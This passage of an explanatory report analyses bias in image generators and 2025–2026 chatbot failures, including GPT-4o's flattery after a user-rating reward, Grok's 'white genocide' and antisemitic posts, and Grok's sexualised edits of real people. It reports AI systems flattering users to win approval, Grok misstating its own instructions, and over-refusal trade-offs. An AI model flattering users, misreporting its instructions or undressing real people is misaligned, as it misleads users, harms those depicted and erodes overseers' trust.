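With either instruction, DALL·E 3's accuracy on race fell from 64.9 per cent to about 56.5 per cent, which means it went from being wrong about 2.5 of the seven groups in an average picture to about 3. Its accuracy on which race dominated fell less, from 77.4 to about 72 per cent. The paper's headline figure, a 182 per cent rise in divergence from the real level of diversity, sounds much worse, but it matches the average of a 57 per cent rise in the surplus for race and a 307 per cent rise for sex. The rise for sex is so large because DALL·E 3 started with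 a surplus of only 5 per cent.

More surprisingly, the pictures were often inaccurate to begin with. OpenAI may already have been rewriting the prompts to add variety, but Stable Diffusion 2, which doesn't rewrite prompts, also scored only about 64 per cent on race. FairFace probably accounts for some of the errors. If it mislabels one of 20 White delegates as Latino, the whole picture counts as showing an extra group.

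The instructions also made no exception for history. A model told to suppose that anyone could have been a delegate is arguably following instructions when it draws a convention of diverse delegates. The experiment therefore measures the effect of a rule without that exception, and a more careful instruction might cause fewer historical errors.

### Supplying the facts first

Wan and colleagues then kept the diversity instructions and tried to correct the errors they caused. They first had a language model reason step by step before it wrote the image prompt. This sometimes failed because the model's output identified the participants in an event as all men, then described how to include women anyway because the instruction called for diversity.

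Their remedy, Fact-Augmented Intervention, adds information about the race or sex of the people who took part in the event to the prompt before DALL·E 3 draws the picture. In one version, a language model generates this information itself. In the other, a program searches Wikipedia for it and a language model summarises the results. The table gives DALL·E 3's scores in per cent, averaged over the two diversity instructions.

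| Prompt | Accuracy, race | Surplus, race | Accuracy, sex | Surplus, sex |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No diversity instruction | 64.9 | 19.0 | 78.4 | 5.2 |
| Diversity instruction | 56.5 | 29.7 | 70.7 | 21.2 |
| With step-by-step reasoning | 63.9 | 22.3 | 70.9 | 22.5 |
| With facts from the model's memory | 63.5 | 24.1 | 79.2 | 7.1 |
| With facts from Wikipedia | 69.0 | 14.7 | 78.4 | 4.7 |

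(One of the rows behind the averages for sex is identical for DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion on every score, which looks like a copying error. The other instruction gives nearly the same averages by itself.)

Using facts from Wikipedia restored all the accuracy lost to the diversity instruction and made the pictures more accurate on race than they had been without the instruction. Using facts from the model's memory improved accuracy on sex, but on race it did no better than ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

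The Wikipedia version had an advantage, though, because it searched Wikipedia for facts the same way the researchers had when they made the answer key. If Wikipedia has wrong or missing information about who took part in an event, the remedy and the key will share the error, and the score won't reveal it. The method also needs an image model that can follow long prompts. Stable Diffusion produced meaningless pictures when given the added facts, so the researchers tested the remedy only on DALL·E 3. They worked only in English, and couldn't test Gemini because Google had switched off its pictures of people.

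A larger limitation is that DoFaiR contains only historical cases. A generator that never added variety would outscore one that followed the diversity instructions, and it would lose no points for drawing only male doctors.

### Scoring both mistakes

*Beyond Overcorrection* (Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues, 2025) introduced DivBench, a benchmark that counts both errors. It has only 60 prompts. Twenty, such as "farmer" and "CEO", leave both race and sex open. Twenty call for a particular sex because of the word itself ("actress"), a rule ("pope") or the historical record ("president of the United States"). The other 20, such as "samurai", call for a particular race. The researchers checked these assignments against Wikipedia and Wikidata, a public database of facts.

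For each prompt, the answer key lists the labels that would be appropriate, and a vision-language model (a language model that also takes pictures as input) labels the people in the generated pictures. The scores are

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{correct labels}}{\text{labels found in the pictures}} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{correct labels}}{\text{labels in the answer key}}$$

Low precision means too much diversity and low recall means too little. A combined score, F1, is their harmonic mean: $2PR/(P+R)$.

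Suppose two generators draw farmers and popes, and only the labels for sex matter. The key lists "female" and "male" for farmers and "male" for popes. The first generator draws only men, so its precision is 1 for both prompts, but its recall is 1/2 for farmers and 1 for popes. The second draws men and women every time, so its recall is 1 for both prompts, but its precision is 1 for farmers and 1/2 for popes. On average, the first has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.75, and the second has the reverse. Both have an F1 of 0.86, so a developer who looks only at F1 can't tell whether a generator leaves out women farmers or invents female popes.

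The formulas also count labels rather than people. Unless the scorer sets a minimum share, one woman among 100 farmers is enough for full recall. Some of the labels are questionable too. For example, "Olympic medal winner" is in the list of prompts that call for a particular race.

Friedrich and colleagues made 100 pictures per prompt with each of nine generators. All but Adobe's Firefly had high precision. Firefly's low precision is consistent with the Black Vikings it drew for a reporter in 2024. It also had the highest recall and the best F1, with DALL·E 3 second. The versions of Stable Diffusion and Flux they tested had low recall, as did Google's Imagen 3. By mid-2025, most of these generators showed too little variety, and overcorrection was mainly a problem at Adobe.

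The researchers also tried three ways of adding variety to Stable Diffusion 3.5. The simplest pushed each image towards a random sex and race, whatever the prompt. This raised recall but also produced images of female popes. The other two methods first had a language model, Llama 3, repeatedly complete a sentence about the person in the prompt, "The face of a … is that of a … person from … descent", and used a majority vote to decide which attributes should vary. One then steered the image during diffusion, while the other wrote the attributes into the prompt. The latter had the best precision, recall and F1 of everything they compared, including Firefly.

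This supports Albergotti's view that better use of language models could fix the historical errors, and the method needed no new image model. But it depends on Llama's answers, so if Llama completes the sentence about CEOs with "male" every time, the majority vote will confirm the stereotype. The test prompts were also very short, and a request for a farmer at his daughter's wedding in Lagos gives the language model much more to interpret.

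### Instructions that backfire

Naming the attributes seems to matter, because vaguer instructions have done much worse. Besides linking system prompts to gender associations, Park and colleagues measured the skew in the pictures themselves under different instructions, on a scale from 0 (an even spread across groups) to 1 (the greatest possible skew). The table gives their results for plain occupations in two openly available generators that use a language model to process prompts.

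| What the researchers changed | Qwen-Image | SANA 1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.859 | 0.857 |
| Removed the system prompt | 0.845 | 0.847 |
| Added a fixed fairness instruction | 0.880 | 0.872 |
| Had a language model rewrite the user's prompt | 0.850 | 0.862 |
| Used FairPro | 0.804 | 0.746 |

Removing the system prompt reduced the skew by only about 0.01. System prompts may affect how these models process a request, but nearly all of the skew in the pictures must have had other causes.

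The fixed fairness instruction made the skew slightly worse, possibly because a portrait can show only one person and the generator makes each picture separately. A model instructed to be diverse can't adjust for the fact that its last nine botanists were men. Rewriting the user's prompt did little because it added vague words, turning "A doctor" into "A healthcare professional in diverse settings". DivBench's rewriting worked better, probably because it specified which sex and race to draw.

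FairPro, the researchers' own method, uses a language model to identify the stereotypes a request is likely to trigger and write a new system prompt for that request, without changing anything the user specified. It did best, although SANA's pictures matched the prompt slightly less well. A score of 0.75 or 0.80 is still far from an even spread.

Adding detail to a prompt can also create new skews. When Park and colleagues added one attribute, the attributes they left unspecified became more uniform. For example, the prompt "a female civil engineer" often produced White women with blonde hair.

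*Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (2025) describes a program that searches for ordinary-looking prompts that bring out a model's biases. It found such prompts even for models that other researchers had debiased and that looked balanced on hand-written prompts. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, it found prompts that pushed the share of men as high as 76 per cent. A developer who balances the pictures for "a doctor" may still leave those for "a doctor unwinding after a long shift" skewed.

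### What reward models prefer

Preference tuning can work against all of these methods, because the reward models that developers use for it score some demographic groups higher than others. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave a generator the prompt "A photo of a doctor" and searched for starting noise that would produce, say, an Asian woman. They then adjusted the noise step by step to raise the picture's score from a reward model, without changing the generator or the prompt.

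With HPS, a widely used reward model, 89.2 per cent of the people who did not look White at the start looked White at the end. The figure was 76.1 per cent with ImageReward and 36.2 per cent when the researchers used CLIP as a scorer. People who looked White at the start nearly always still looked White at the end.

The researchers also ran the process in reverse, lowering the reward score instead of raising it, and the people mostly kept their original ethnicity. This suggests that the reward models caused the return to the generator's usual White doctor. If the unusual starting noise had simply been fragile, any change to it would have had the same effect. However, the researchers used CLIP to classify race, and it has biases too.

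Sexualisation followed a similar pattern. Raising the score from PickScore, another reward model, made sexual content 19 per cent more common on average in pictures of women, compared with 7 per cent in pictures of men. Raising the score could also remove clothes from a doctor who was fully dressed at the start.

Abdel Magid and colleagues used the reward models to score existing pictures of faces. The models tended to score men higher for jobs that mostly men do in the United States, and women higher for jobs that mostly women do. But they still scored men higher for many jobs with a majority of women, while they didn't score women higher for jobs with a majority of men. HPS and ImageReward also scored White people highest even for prompts such as "dishonest", so they don't simply link White faces with good qualities.

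These experiments adjusted noise in small, fast generators and did not retrain a commercial product. Preference tuning changes the model itself to raise the same kind of score, so it could have a similar effect, but the experiments didn't test that.

### Current products

Stereotypes remain common in the newest commercial generators. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) turned stereotypes from two collections of sentences into scenes that leave the relevant detail open, such as "A person sprinting on a track field". A vision-language model rated each picture from 0 to 5 for how strongly it showed the stereotype. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 averaged 3.49 and Google's Nano Banana 2 averaged 3.16, compared with 3.22 for Stable Diffusion 3, an older open model. When a prompt described a bride and groom at an outdoor wedding, all four models tested drew a White couple.

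These averages are high partly because the researchers kept only the 1,831 of their 4,705 original scenes for which Qwen-Image leaned towards the stereotype. The scores therefore don't measure how often an ordinary user will see a stereotype, but they do show that the commercial products share many of Qwen-Image's defaults. GPT Image 2 matched the prompt in 99.6 per cent of its pictures and still scored highest for stereotypes, so better prompt-following hasn't removed them. Nano Banana 2 returned no picture for 21 per cent of the requests, mostly those about race, religion and professions. If the missing pictures would have been the most stereotyped, its lower average understates the problem.

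*Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation* (Park, Min and colleagues, 2026) found that commercial models produced biased results more often in storyboards and comics than in photos. The rate was 25.9 per cent for photos, 9.6 percentage points higher for storyboards and 18.2 points higher for comics. Stories show people interacting, which gives the model more roles to assign.

*EmergencyBias* (2026) points out that most audits examine who appears in a picture and how the person looks, but rarely what different groups are doing. The Guardian's *Google’s AI Nano Banana Pro accused of generating racialised ‘white saviour’ visuals*, published in December 2025, shows why roles matter. Given the prompt "volunteer helps children in Africa" tens of times, Nano Banana Pro drew a White woman surrounded by Black children in all but two cases, often with grass-roofed huts behind them. Some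 pictures included unrequested logos of large charities.

The stereotype in these pictures is in who helps and who needs help. A program that counts faces would miss it, since the pictures contain both White and Black people. Charities have published photographs like these for decades, so the training data are a plausible cause, but the pictures alone aren't enough to rule out prompt rewriting or tuning.

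KhudaBukhsh (2026), in *‘Make this face look gay’*, describes a different gap, between a model's text answers and its image edits. He and his students showed 1,002 AI-generated faces to OpenAI's GPT Image 1 Mini and Google's original Nano Banana, and asked whether each person was gay or straight. Both models refused, explaining that appearance doesn't reveal sexual orientation. When asked instead to make the person "look gay" or "look straight", OpenAI's model complied more than 70 per cent of the time and Google's more than 99 per cent.

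The edits were consistent enough for a separate classifier to tell the "gay" faces from the "straight" ones 83 to 88 per cent of the time. Both models also made people look as if they did or didn't have a criminal record in more than 97 per cent of cases. The developers most likely trained the models to decline to answer the question in words but didn't extend the rule to edits, though KhudaBukhsh says the origin of the visual stereotypes is unclear. Whether refusing would be better is also debatable, since a user who asks for a stereotype has less reason to complain about getting one than a user who only asked for a picture of a volunteer.

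### Which default is right?

Better judgement about context resolves requests that have a factual answer, such as those for popes, but it doesn't determine who should appear when someone asks for a doctor. Park and colleagues measured skew against an even distribution because earlier studies did, and they acknowledge that the right distribution depends on context.

An even spread has the advantage of requiring no statistics, but each group's share depends on how someone draws up the list of groups, not on any facts about doctors. A quarter of the doctors would be "Western" with DivBench's four racial categories, and a seventh would be White with FairFace's seven.

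Matching the real proportions avoids this, but good figures exist for only some jobs and places. A girl who asks for pictures of engineers would also see mostly men, because most engineers are men. Some developers may be moving towards real proportions unintentionally, if they tune their products with reward models that favour the more common sex in each job in the United States.

Another option is to match what people expect where the user lives. The prompt's language is one possible clue, but current products handle it badly. According to Infobae's *La IA tiene sesgos al crear imágenes de mujeres, generando más estereotipos* (2026), researchers at the Universidad Europea made 359 portraits of women with Copilot, Leonardo, Firefly and Midjourney. Firefly included Black and Latina women when the prompt was in English, but showed mostly White women when it was in Spanish. The sample is small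 for four products and two languages, but few people would defend a default that shows Spanish speakers fewer Latinas. The report attributes the difference to training data that are mostly in English. It may also be that whatever Adobe uses to add variety works best on English prompts.

Even knowing the user's location would not be enough to determine what the user wanted. A teacher in Nairobi who asks for "a volunteer" might expect a Kenyan, or might be preparing a lesson about foreign aid. Adding local details can also produce stereotypes, such as the kangaroos in the rewritten Australian prompts.

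Leaving the choice to the user might avoid the dispute, but only if the generator follows the user's instructions. Dai and colleagues tested this by adding either the stereotyped detail or its opposite to each scene. In the scenes where Qwen-Image's default was strongest, it followed 97 per cent of the requests that agreed with the stereotype and only 54 per cent of those that went against it. It drew the stereotype in 31 per cent of the pictures where they had asked for the opposite. When they asked for "a woman mover helping with relocation", every picture showed a man. They ran this comparison only on Qwen-Image and Stable Diffusion 3, and the newest commercial models may follow such requests more reliably.

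Relying on user choice also puts the work on the people the default leaves out. A White man who wants a doctor who looks like him can type "a doctor", while a Black woman has to type "a Black woman doctor" and, with some generators, may still not get the image she asked for. Many users won't specify anything, so the developer still needs a default.

Surveys could help with that default if respondents saw several sets of pictures of doctors and chose the set a product should produce. The human raters in Dai and colleagues' study instead judged whether an association is a real stereotype, and they said yes about three-quarters of the time. Someone can recognise a stereotype and still want the picture to match the profession's actual makeup.

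## 2025: Chatbot failures whose causes the developers published

Google has never published the instruction, reward or training examples behind Gemini's pictures of Black and Asian Nazi soldiers, so outsiders have had to guess the cause. Developers disclosed more about some chatbot failures in 2025. OpenAI explained why an update had made ChatGPT flatter its users, and xAI explained why Grok, its chatbot on the social network X, had talked about "white genocide" and praised Hitler. Chatbots share some components with image generators, mainly system prompts and tuning towards what people like, so these accounts help explain how a small change to the prompt or the tuning can affect many requests.

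### An update that flattered its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. Users complained at once that it praised everything. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that when someone jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". OpenAI called the behaviour sycophancy and said that besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Staff changed the system prompt late on 27 April to reduce the effect and began restoring an earlier version of the model the next day.

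In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and gave little detail. A few days later it published a much fuller one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Willison (2025), in a post of the same title, found the first explanation "relatively thin" and compared the second to a good report on a service outage.

OpenAI said it trains each update partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to prompts, several reward signals score the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, such as those to memory and data freshness, had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

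A made-up example shows how this could happen without anyone meaning to reward flattery. Suppose the total reward for an answer is

$$R = (1-\lambda)\,r_{\text{main}} + \lambda\,r_{\text{thumbs}}$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight on users' ratings. For the cereal café, a candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 with users, and a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. With $\lambda = 0.3$ the candid answer wins by 0.71 to 0.69. With $\lambda = 0.4$ the flattering one wins by 0.72 to 0.68.

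Training then favours flattery for every prompt with scores like these, whether the user asked about a business, a poem or a quarrel with a sister. The change in weight makes no difference where users prefer the correct answer, as they usually do in arithmetic. A developer could therefore run many mathematics and coding tests on the new model and see nothing wrong.

### Good numbers and uneasy testers

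The results of OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, as did those of its A/B test, which gave the new version to a small number of users. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that these users preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. But the A/B test was a poor check on this change because it measured users' approval, which the new reward had trained the model to win.

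OpenAI's launch process included no test for sycophancy, although the company's published rules for its models discouraged it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Anthropic, a competitor, had developed such a test in 2022. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impression against the favourable numbers and decided to launch, which it later called "the wrong call".

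The sequence of events is well supported. Staff knew first-hand which tests they had run, the admissions embarrassed the company, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, give much the same account. There is less evidence for the explanation of what changed the model's behaviour. OpenAI called it an "early assessment" and did not publish the reward weights, the A/B test results, or any comparison of models trained with and without the new signal. It may have had such comparisons, since its engineers had made many candidate versions with slightly different recipes.

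If restoring the older version removed the worst flattery, that is some evidence that the update caused it. But the rollback undid all the changes at once, so it can't separate the effects of the thumbs signal, the memory features and the data.

OpenAI said that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees told the reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss it. Both statements could be true if the channel was separate from the formal testing. If OpenAI overruled a warning, it needs to change who can stop a launch, in addition to improving its tests.

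The March version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic. OpenAI said it gave more balanced responses, but Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and these included the March version. The company kept it because it didn't want to lose gains in mathematics, science and coding. The new reward in April can therefore explain why the flattery got worse, but not why it was already there in March.

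OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, let some volunteers try certain updates early, and announce even subtle changes. It also promised to block a launch over bad behaviour even when the A/B tests looked good. In August 2025 it released GPT-5, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe as less validating. Psychiatrists who compared it with GPT-4o found it better at detecting mental health problems. This is evidence that the model improved, but outsiders can't tell how much the new launch rules contributed.

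### The goblins

A year after the flattery, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) used measurements to trace why the company's models kept mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175 per cent after GPT-5.1 launched in late 2025.

Staff traced most of the mentions of "goblin" to "Nerdy", one of several personalities that users could choose. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions, so it used the word about 78 times as often per response as the rest of ChatGPT. Staff then compared answers that contained creature words with answers to the same training tasks that did not. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets they examined, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the answers with creature words.

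This explained the goblins in Nerdy's answers but not the ones elsewhere. OpenAI tracked mentions during training and found that as they rose with the Nerdy prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion without it. It concluded that the habit had spread from Nerdy to other settings. One likely cause was that staff reused the model's own answers as training examples, so the model learned to imitate a habit it had been rewarded for. GPT-5.5 launched without the Nerdy personality but still mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did.

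The evidence that the reward favoured goblins is strong, because staff compared answers to identical tasks. The evidence that the reward caused goblins to spread beyond the Nerdy personality is weaker, because a second reward or dataset that raised the use of creature words everywhere would produce the same parallel rise. The clearest test would have been to train a model without the Nerdy reward, but OpenAI didn't report doing so. Mentions in GPT-5.4 fell after OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, but they would have fallen even if the reward hadn't caused the spread, because two-thirds of ChatGPT's goblin mentions had come from Nerdy.

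OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training by then. The company added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, to suppress mentions of goblins. It also said that the investigation had produced new tools for auditing its models' behaviour. Mentioning goblins is harmless, but a reward meant to affect 2.5 per cent of responses seems to have changed a good part of the rest, and OpenAI took months to work out why.

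### Grok and "white genocide"

An instruction in a system prompt takes effect as soon as someone adds it, without the weeks of training through which a reward changes a model. In February 2025 users of X found that Grok's system prompt, which xAI left open to users, contained an instruction to ignore sources claiming that Elon Musk, who owns xAI, or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and said xAI reversed the change once people pointed it out.

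Early on 14 May 2025, Grok began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about other things. Experts and a South African court have rejected the idea. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, people's questions included how often HBO had renamed its streaming service and what a baseball player had earned. The behavior lasted a few hours, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025).

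xAI said that at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, someone had made "an unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the Grok bot on X. The change told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and whoever made it had got round the company's review. xAI promised to publish its system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, to add checks so that employees couldn't change a prompt without review, and to have staff watch Grok's answers around the clock. In a passage quoted by Beebom's *xAI Responds to Grok’s “White Genocide” Posts, Blames Unauthorized Modification*, it said the public would be able to comment on "every prompt change".

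The start time and target of the change are xAI's own claims. The company didn't identify the person responsible, and the only known wording of the instruction comes from Grok. AI Futures Project's *Make The Prompt Public* reproduces that wording, which told Grok to "ensure this perspective is reflected in your responses, even if the query is unrelated". This closely fits the replies about baseball, but the essay warns that Grok may have invented it. Grok's statements about its instructions were unreliable, because when CNBC asked whether anyone had programmed it to promote the idea, it said no.

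xAI also blamed the same change when Grok expressed doubt about how many Jews the Nazis had murdered, according to *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*. The supposed instruction mentions only South Africa, though it does call for scepticism about "mainstream narratives" there, and the model might have carried that attitude over to another subject. Without the real text, nobody outside xAI can test this.

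### Sixteen hours in July

xAI did publish its prompts, and less than two months later Grok failed again in a way that readers of those prompts could not have foreseen. On 8 July it praised Hitler, repeated antisemitic conspiracy theories and called itself "MechaHitler".

xAI gave much more detail this time. According to *Groks instructies*, a web page that reproduces the company's thread on X, an update to code outside the language model took effect at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July and gave Grok eleven outdated instructions. xAI switched the bot off about 16 hours later, at about 3:13 p.m. the next day.

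xAI said its staff looked for the cause by running ablations, removing parts of the system one at a time to see which ones mattered, and singled out three instructions. The first told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The second told it to reflect the tone, context and language of a post in its response, and the third to reply "just like a human" and keep things engaging. Gold quotes the same three instructions in *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts*, so the wording doesn't depend on the repost.

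None of the three instructions mentions Jews or Hitler. A bot that follows them would join in the banter in a thread about football, but in a thread full of hatred it would match that tone and try to amuse the author, without regard for giving offence. xAI said the instructions had led Grok to reinforce the leanings of earlier posts in a thread instead of refusing to go along with them.

The account is plausible, and ablation is the right kind of test. But xAI published no results from it, such as how often Grok produced antisemitic replies with and without each line. The end of the posts doesn't confirm that the instructions caused them either, because the posts ended when xAI switched the bot off. Before turning it back on, the company deleted the instructions and rebuilt the surrounding system.

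xAI's claim that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model" seems too strong. Three lines about tone can't supply antisemitic tropes, so those must have come from the model's training or from the posts it was answering. In NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), Patrick Hall of George Washington University said he wasn't surprised, since language models initially learn from unfiltered online data. He also said that changes to Grok appeared to have encouraged it to reproduce toxic material.

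Musk contradicted his company too. Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI Apologizes for Grok's Antisemitic Rants That Praised Hitler* quotes a post in which he said that hours of rewriting Grok's instructions had not solved the problem, because "too much garbage" was entering the underlying model. The simplest way to reconcile the two accounts is that the instructions triggered tendencies the model already had. xAI said that its other Grok services were unaffected, which would suggest that the model alone didn't cause the posts.

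In *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?*, the writer Read reports a rival theory suggested by Wyatt Walls, who tests language models, that xAI had put its next model, Grok 4, on X before announcing it. Grok had answered a question about Jeffrey Epstein as if it were Musk, and Grok 4 was known to look up Musk's views before giving its own. This evidence is suggestive, but an instruction to reply like a human might also lead a bot to answer as a particular person.

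Outsiders could check one part of xAI's account against its published prompts. Willison (2025), in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, searched the history of those prompts for the line about political correctness and didn't find it. This is consistent with xAI's explanation that old code had added the line, but it exposed a gap in the company's May promise, because the published file didn't contain all the instructions given to the model. Willison also criticised xAI for updating the file by hand when it could publish each new prompt automatically.

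Publication worked better a few days later, when xAI changed Grok 4's prompt and Willison (2025) could link to the exact change and quote the new line. Before the change, Grok 4 had been answering the question "What is your surname?" by searching the web, where it found jokes about MechaHitler, so the earlier failure had helped cause this one.

xAI also said it had added monitoring and new checks before release. But The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior* noted that it still disclosed little about its training data or how it aligns its models, and that the revised prompts still encouraged politically incorrect claims if Grok had good evidence for them. In March 2026 X was again investigating racist and hateful posts by Grok, according to a machine-written summary in OECD's *X Investigates Grok Chatbot for Generating Racist and Offensive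 Posts* (2026). The new checks had not prevented a recurrence, whatever its cause was.

### What carries over to pictures

The table sets these accounts beside two from image developers.

| Failure | Stated cause | What the developer published as evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT's flattery, April 2025 | New reward from users' ratings, combined with other changes | How staff trained, tested and approved the update; no measurements |
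| Grok on South Africa, May 2025 | Unauthorised change to the prompt | Time of the change, but not its text |
| Grok's antisemitic posts, July 2025 | Old instructions that a code update added | Text, start and end times, and method of investigation; no results |
| ChatGPT's goblins, 2025 to 2026 | Reward for one personality | Word counts and comparisons of answers to the same tasks |
| Fewer women after OpenAI's data filter, 2022 | The filter removed more pictures of women | Comparison of two trained models; word counts |
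| Gemini's historical pictures, February 2024 | Tuning that overlooked cases with no room for variety | A general description; no text or test results |

OpenAI's comparison of image models trained with and without its 2022 data filter is better evidence on the purely technical question than any of the chatbot accounts. But OpenAI found the filter's side effect in its own experiments. When the public has found the fault, image developers have said much less about which tests staff ran, who had doubts and why the company launched anyway. The DALL·E 3 system card comes closest to such an account. In it, OpenAI admitted that it had launched with a weaker version of its prompt rewriting, but explained the choice in only a few words.

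The Grok cases apply most directly to image generators that rewrite prompts. An instruction to vary people's ethnicity can affect a request for Vikings, just as Grok's instruction about South Africa affected its answer to a question about baseball. The July case is also a reason to be cautious about extracted prompts, because even a genuine one may omit lines that other code adds.

This makes a bad instruction a credible explanation for Gemini's pictures, but it doesn't confirm that the instruction was the text that circulated in 2024. AI Futures Project is careful about Grok's account of its own prompt, but it states as fact that someone traced Gemini's pictures to the circulated text. The evidence for that text is no better than the evidence for the instruction that Grok recited.

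The lesson about rewards applies in part to image models. Giving users' ratings more weight in preference tuning could change the pictures for many prompts at once. The goblin case suggests that rewarding glamorous faces in fashion pictures might also change the faces of doctors. Neither OpenAI account shows how large this effect would be in pictures, or which groups it would favour.

User tests would probably be even worse at catching a stereotype than they were at catching flattery, because a stereotype usually can't be seen in a single image. Someone who reads a gushing answer about a cereal café can see the flattery in that answer. If a generator draws 19 male doctors out of 20, most people who ask for a doctor get a good picture of a man and may well press thumbs-up.

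OpenAI's decision to trust its metrics over its testers is not evidence that Google did the same with Gemini. Solana's sources said Google ignored warnings, but only Google's records could confirm that.

The chatbot cases were also easier to solve because ChatGPT and Grok changed within hours of an update. Staff could compare the versions before and after it, and OpenAI could restore the older one. Image generators have drawn mostly male chief executives since the first public versions, so their developers have no better earlier version to restore and no single change that explains the bias.

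## 2025 to 2026: Looser rules and Grok's sexualised edits of real people

In March 2025 OpenAI relaxed its rules on what ChatGPT would draw, because it thought blanket refusals blocked too many harmless requests. xAI went much further. In August 2025 it gave Grok a "spicy" mode for sexual pictures, and in December it let anyone with an account on X use Grok to alter photographs other people had posted. By one estimate, Grok then posted about three million sexualised pictures in eleven days. The immediate cause was that Grok did what users asked, but people dispute why xAI hadn't prevented this and whether it wanted to.

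### The case for fewer refusals

OpenAI introduced its new rules with image generation in GPT-4o, which it said could transform a user's photographs as well as draw new pictures. Jang (2025), who led OpenAI's work on model behaviour and had been DALL·E's product manager, gave the reasons for the change in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*. She wrote that the company was moving away from refusing whole categories of sensitive requests and towards preventing specific real-world harms.

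Her main argument was that staff can easily picture the worst use of a feature but rarely consider what people lose when a company forbids it. Most of these losses are small, such as a joke someone couldn't illustrate, and nobody complains about a use they never discovered. Refusals can also be insulting. The model had previously declined to make a person in a photograph look heavier or more Asian, which implied that being either was offensive.

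Under the new policy, ChatGPT could draw hate symbols in educational or cultural contexts, while OpenAI worked on better ways to detect harmful uses. OpenAI kept stricter rules for anything involving minors. It also stopped deciding which public figures were important enough to protect, and instead offered an opt-out list for people who didn't want its models to depict them. The list suits film stars whose faces the model can already draw, but it does little for private people, because a generator that edits photographs can depict anyone whose picture a user uploads.

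The harm done by over-refusal depends on what users ask for. Suppose a check blocks 95 per cent of harmful edits and 5 per cent of harmless ones. If one request in 100 is harmful, then out of 10,000 requests the check blocks 95 harmful ones and 495 harmless ones, so about five in six refusals are mistakes. If half the requests are harmful, it blocks 4,750 harmful ones and 250 harmless ones, so one refusal in 20 is a mistake. Jang's argument is therefore strong for a product that receives few harmful requests but weak when they are as common as harmless ones.

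She expected some people to say that OpenAI was lowering its safety standards, and thought that would be unfair to the work behind the policy. The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT* pointed out that rivals such as xAI already had fewer restrictions.

In September 2025 OpenAI released Sora 2, a video generator with its own social app. Living people could record themselves and choose who was allowed to put them in a video. Copyright holders had to opt out if they didn't want users to borrow their characters, but within days Sam Altman promised them something closer to opting in. The consent rule for people's likenesses didn't protect the dead, and in October OpenAI paused videos of Martin Luther King Jr. after his estate objected to disrespectful ones. OpenAI also tightened its safeguards after the actor Bryan Cranston appeared in videos without having agreed.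 Despite these gaps, OpenAI had built a form of consent into a popular product about three months before strangers began editing one another's photographs on X.

### From "spicy" mode to one-click edits

xAI's Grok Imagine made images and short videos on Grok's website and in its app. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from a European non-profit that investigates algorithms, dates the "spicy" mode to August 2025 and says it allowed full nudity. Users could make a picture from a written prompt and then choose a preset from a menu to turn it into a sexualised video, according to a complaint by the state of Oregon that IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued* summarises.

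There is a reasonable case for such a mode only if it keeps real people out. X already allowed pornography, and a picture of an imaginary adult depicts nobody who could object. Musk later described the American limit in those terms, as upper-body nudity of "imaginary adult humans". But Grok could also edit photographs of real people.

Users had been asking Grok to undress people for months by then. *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, quotes a worker on the image generator who often saw such requests from the spring of 2025 and estimated that Grok complied with about 90 per cent of them. In June a post on X that drew attention to the problem got more than 27 million views.

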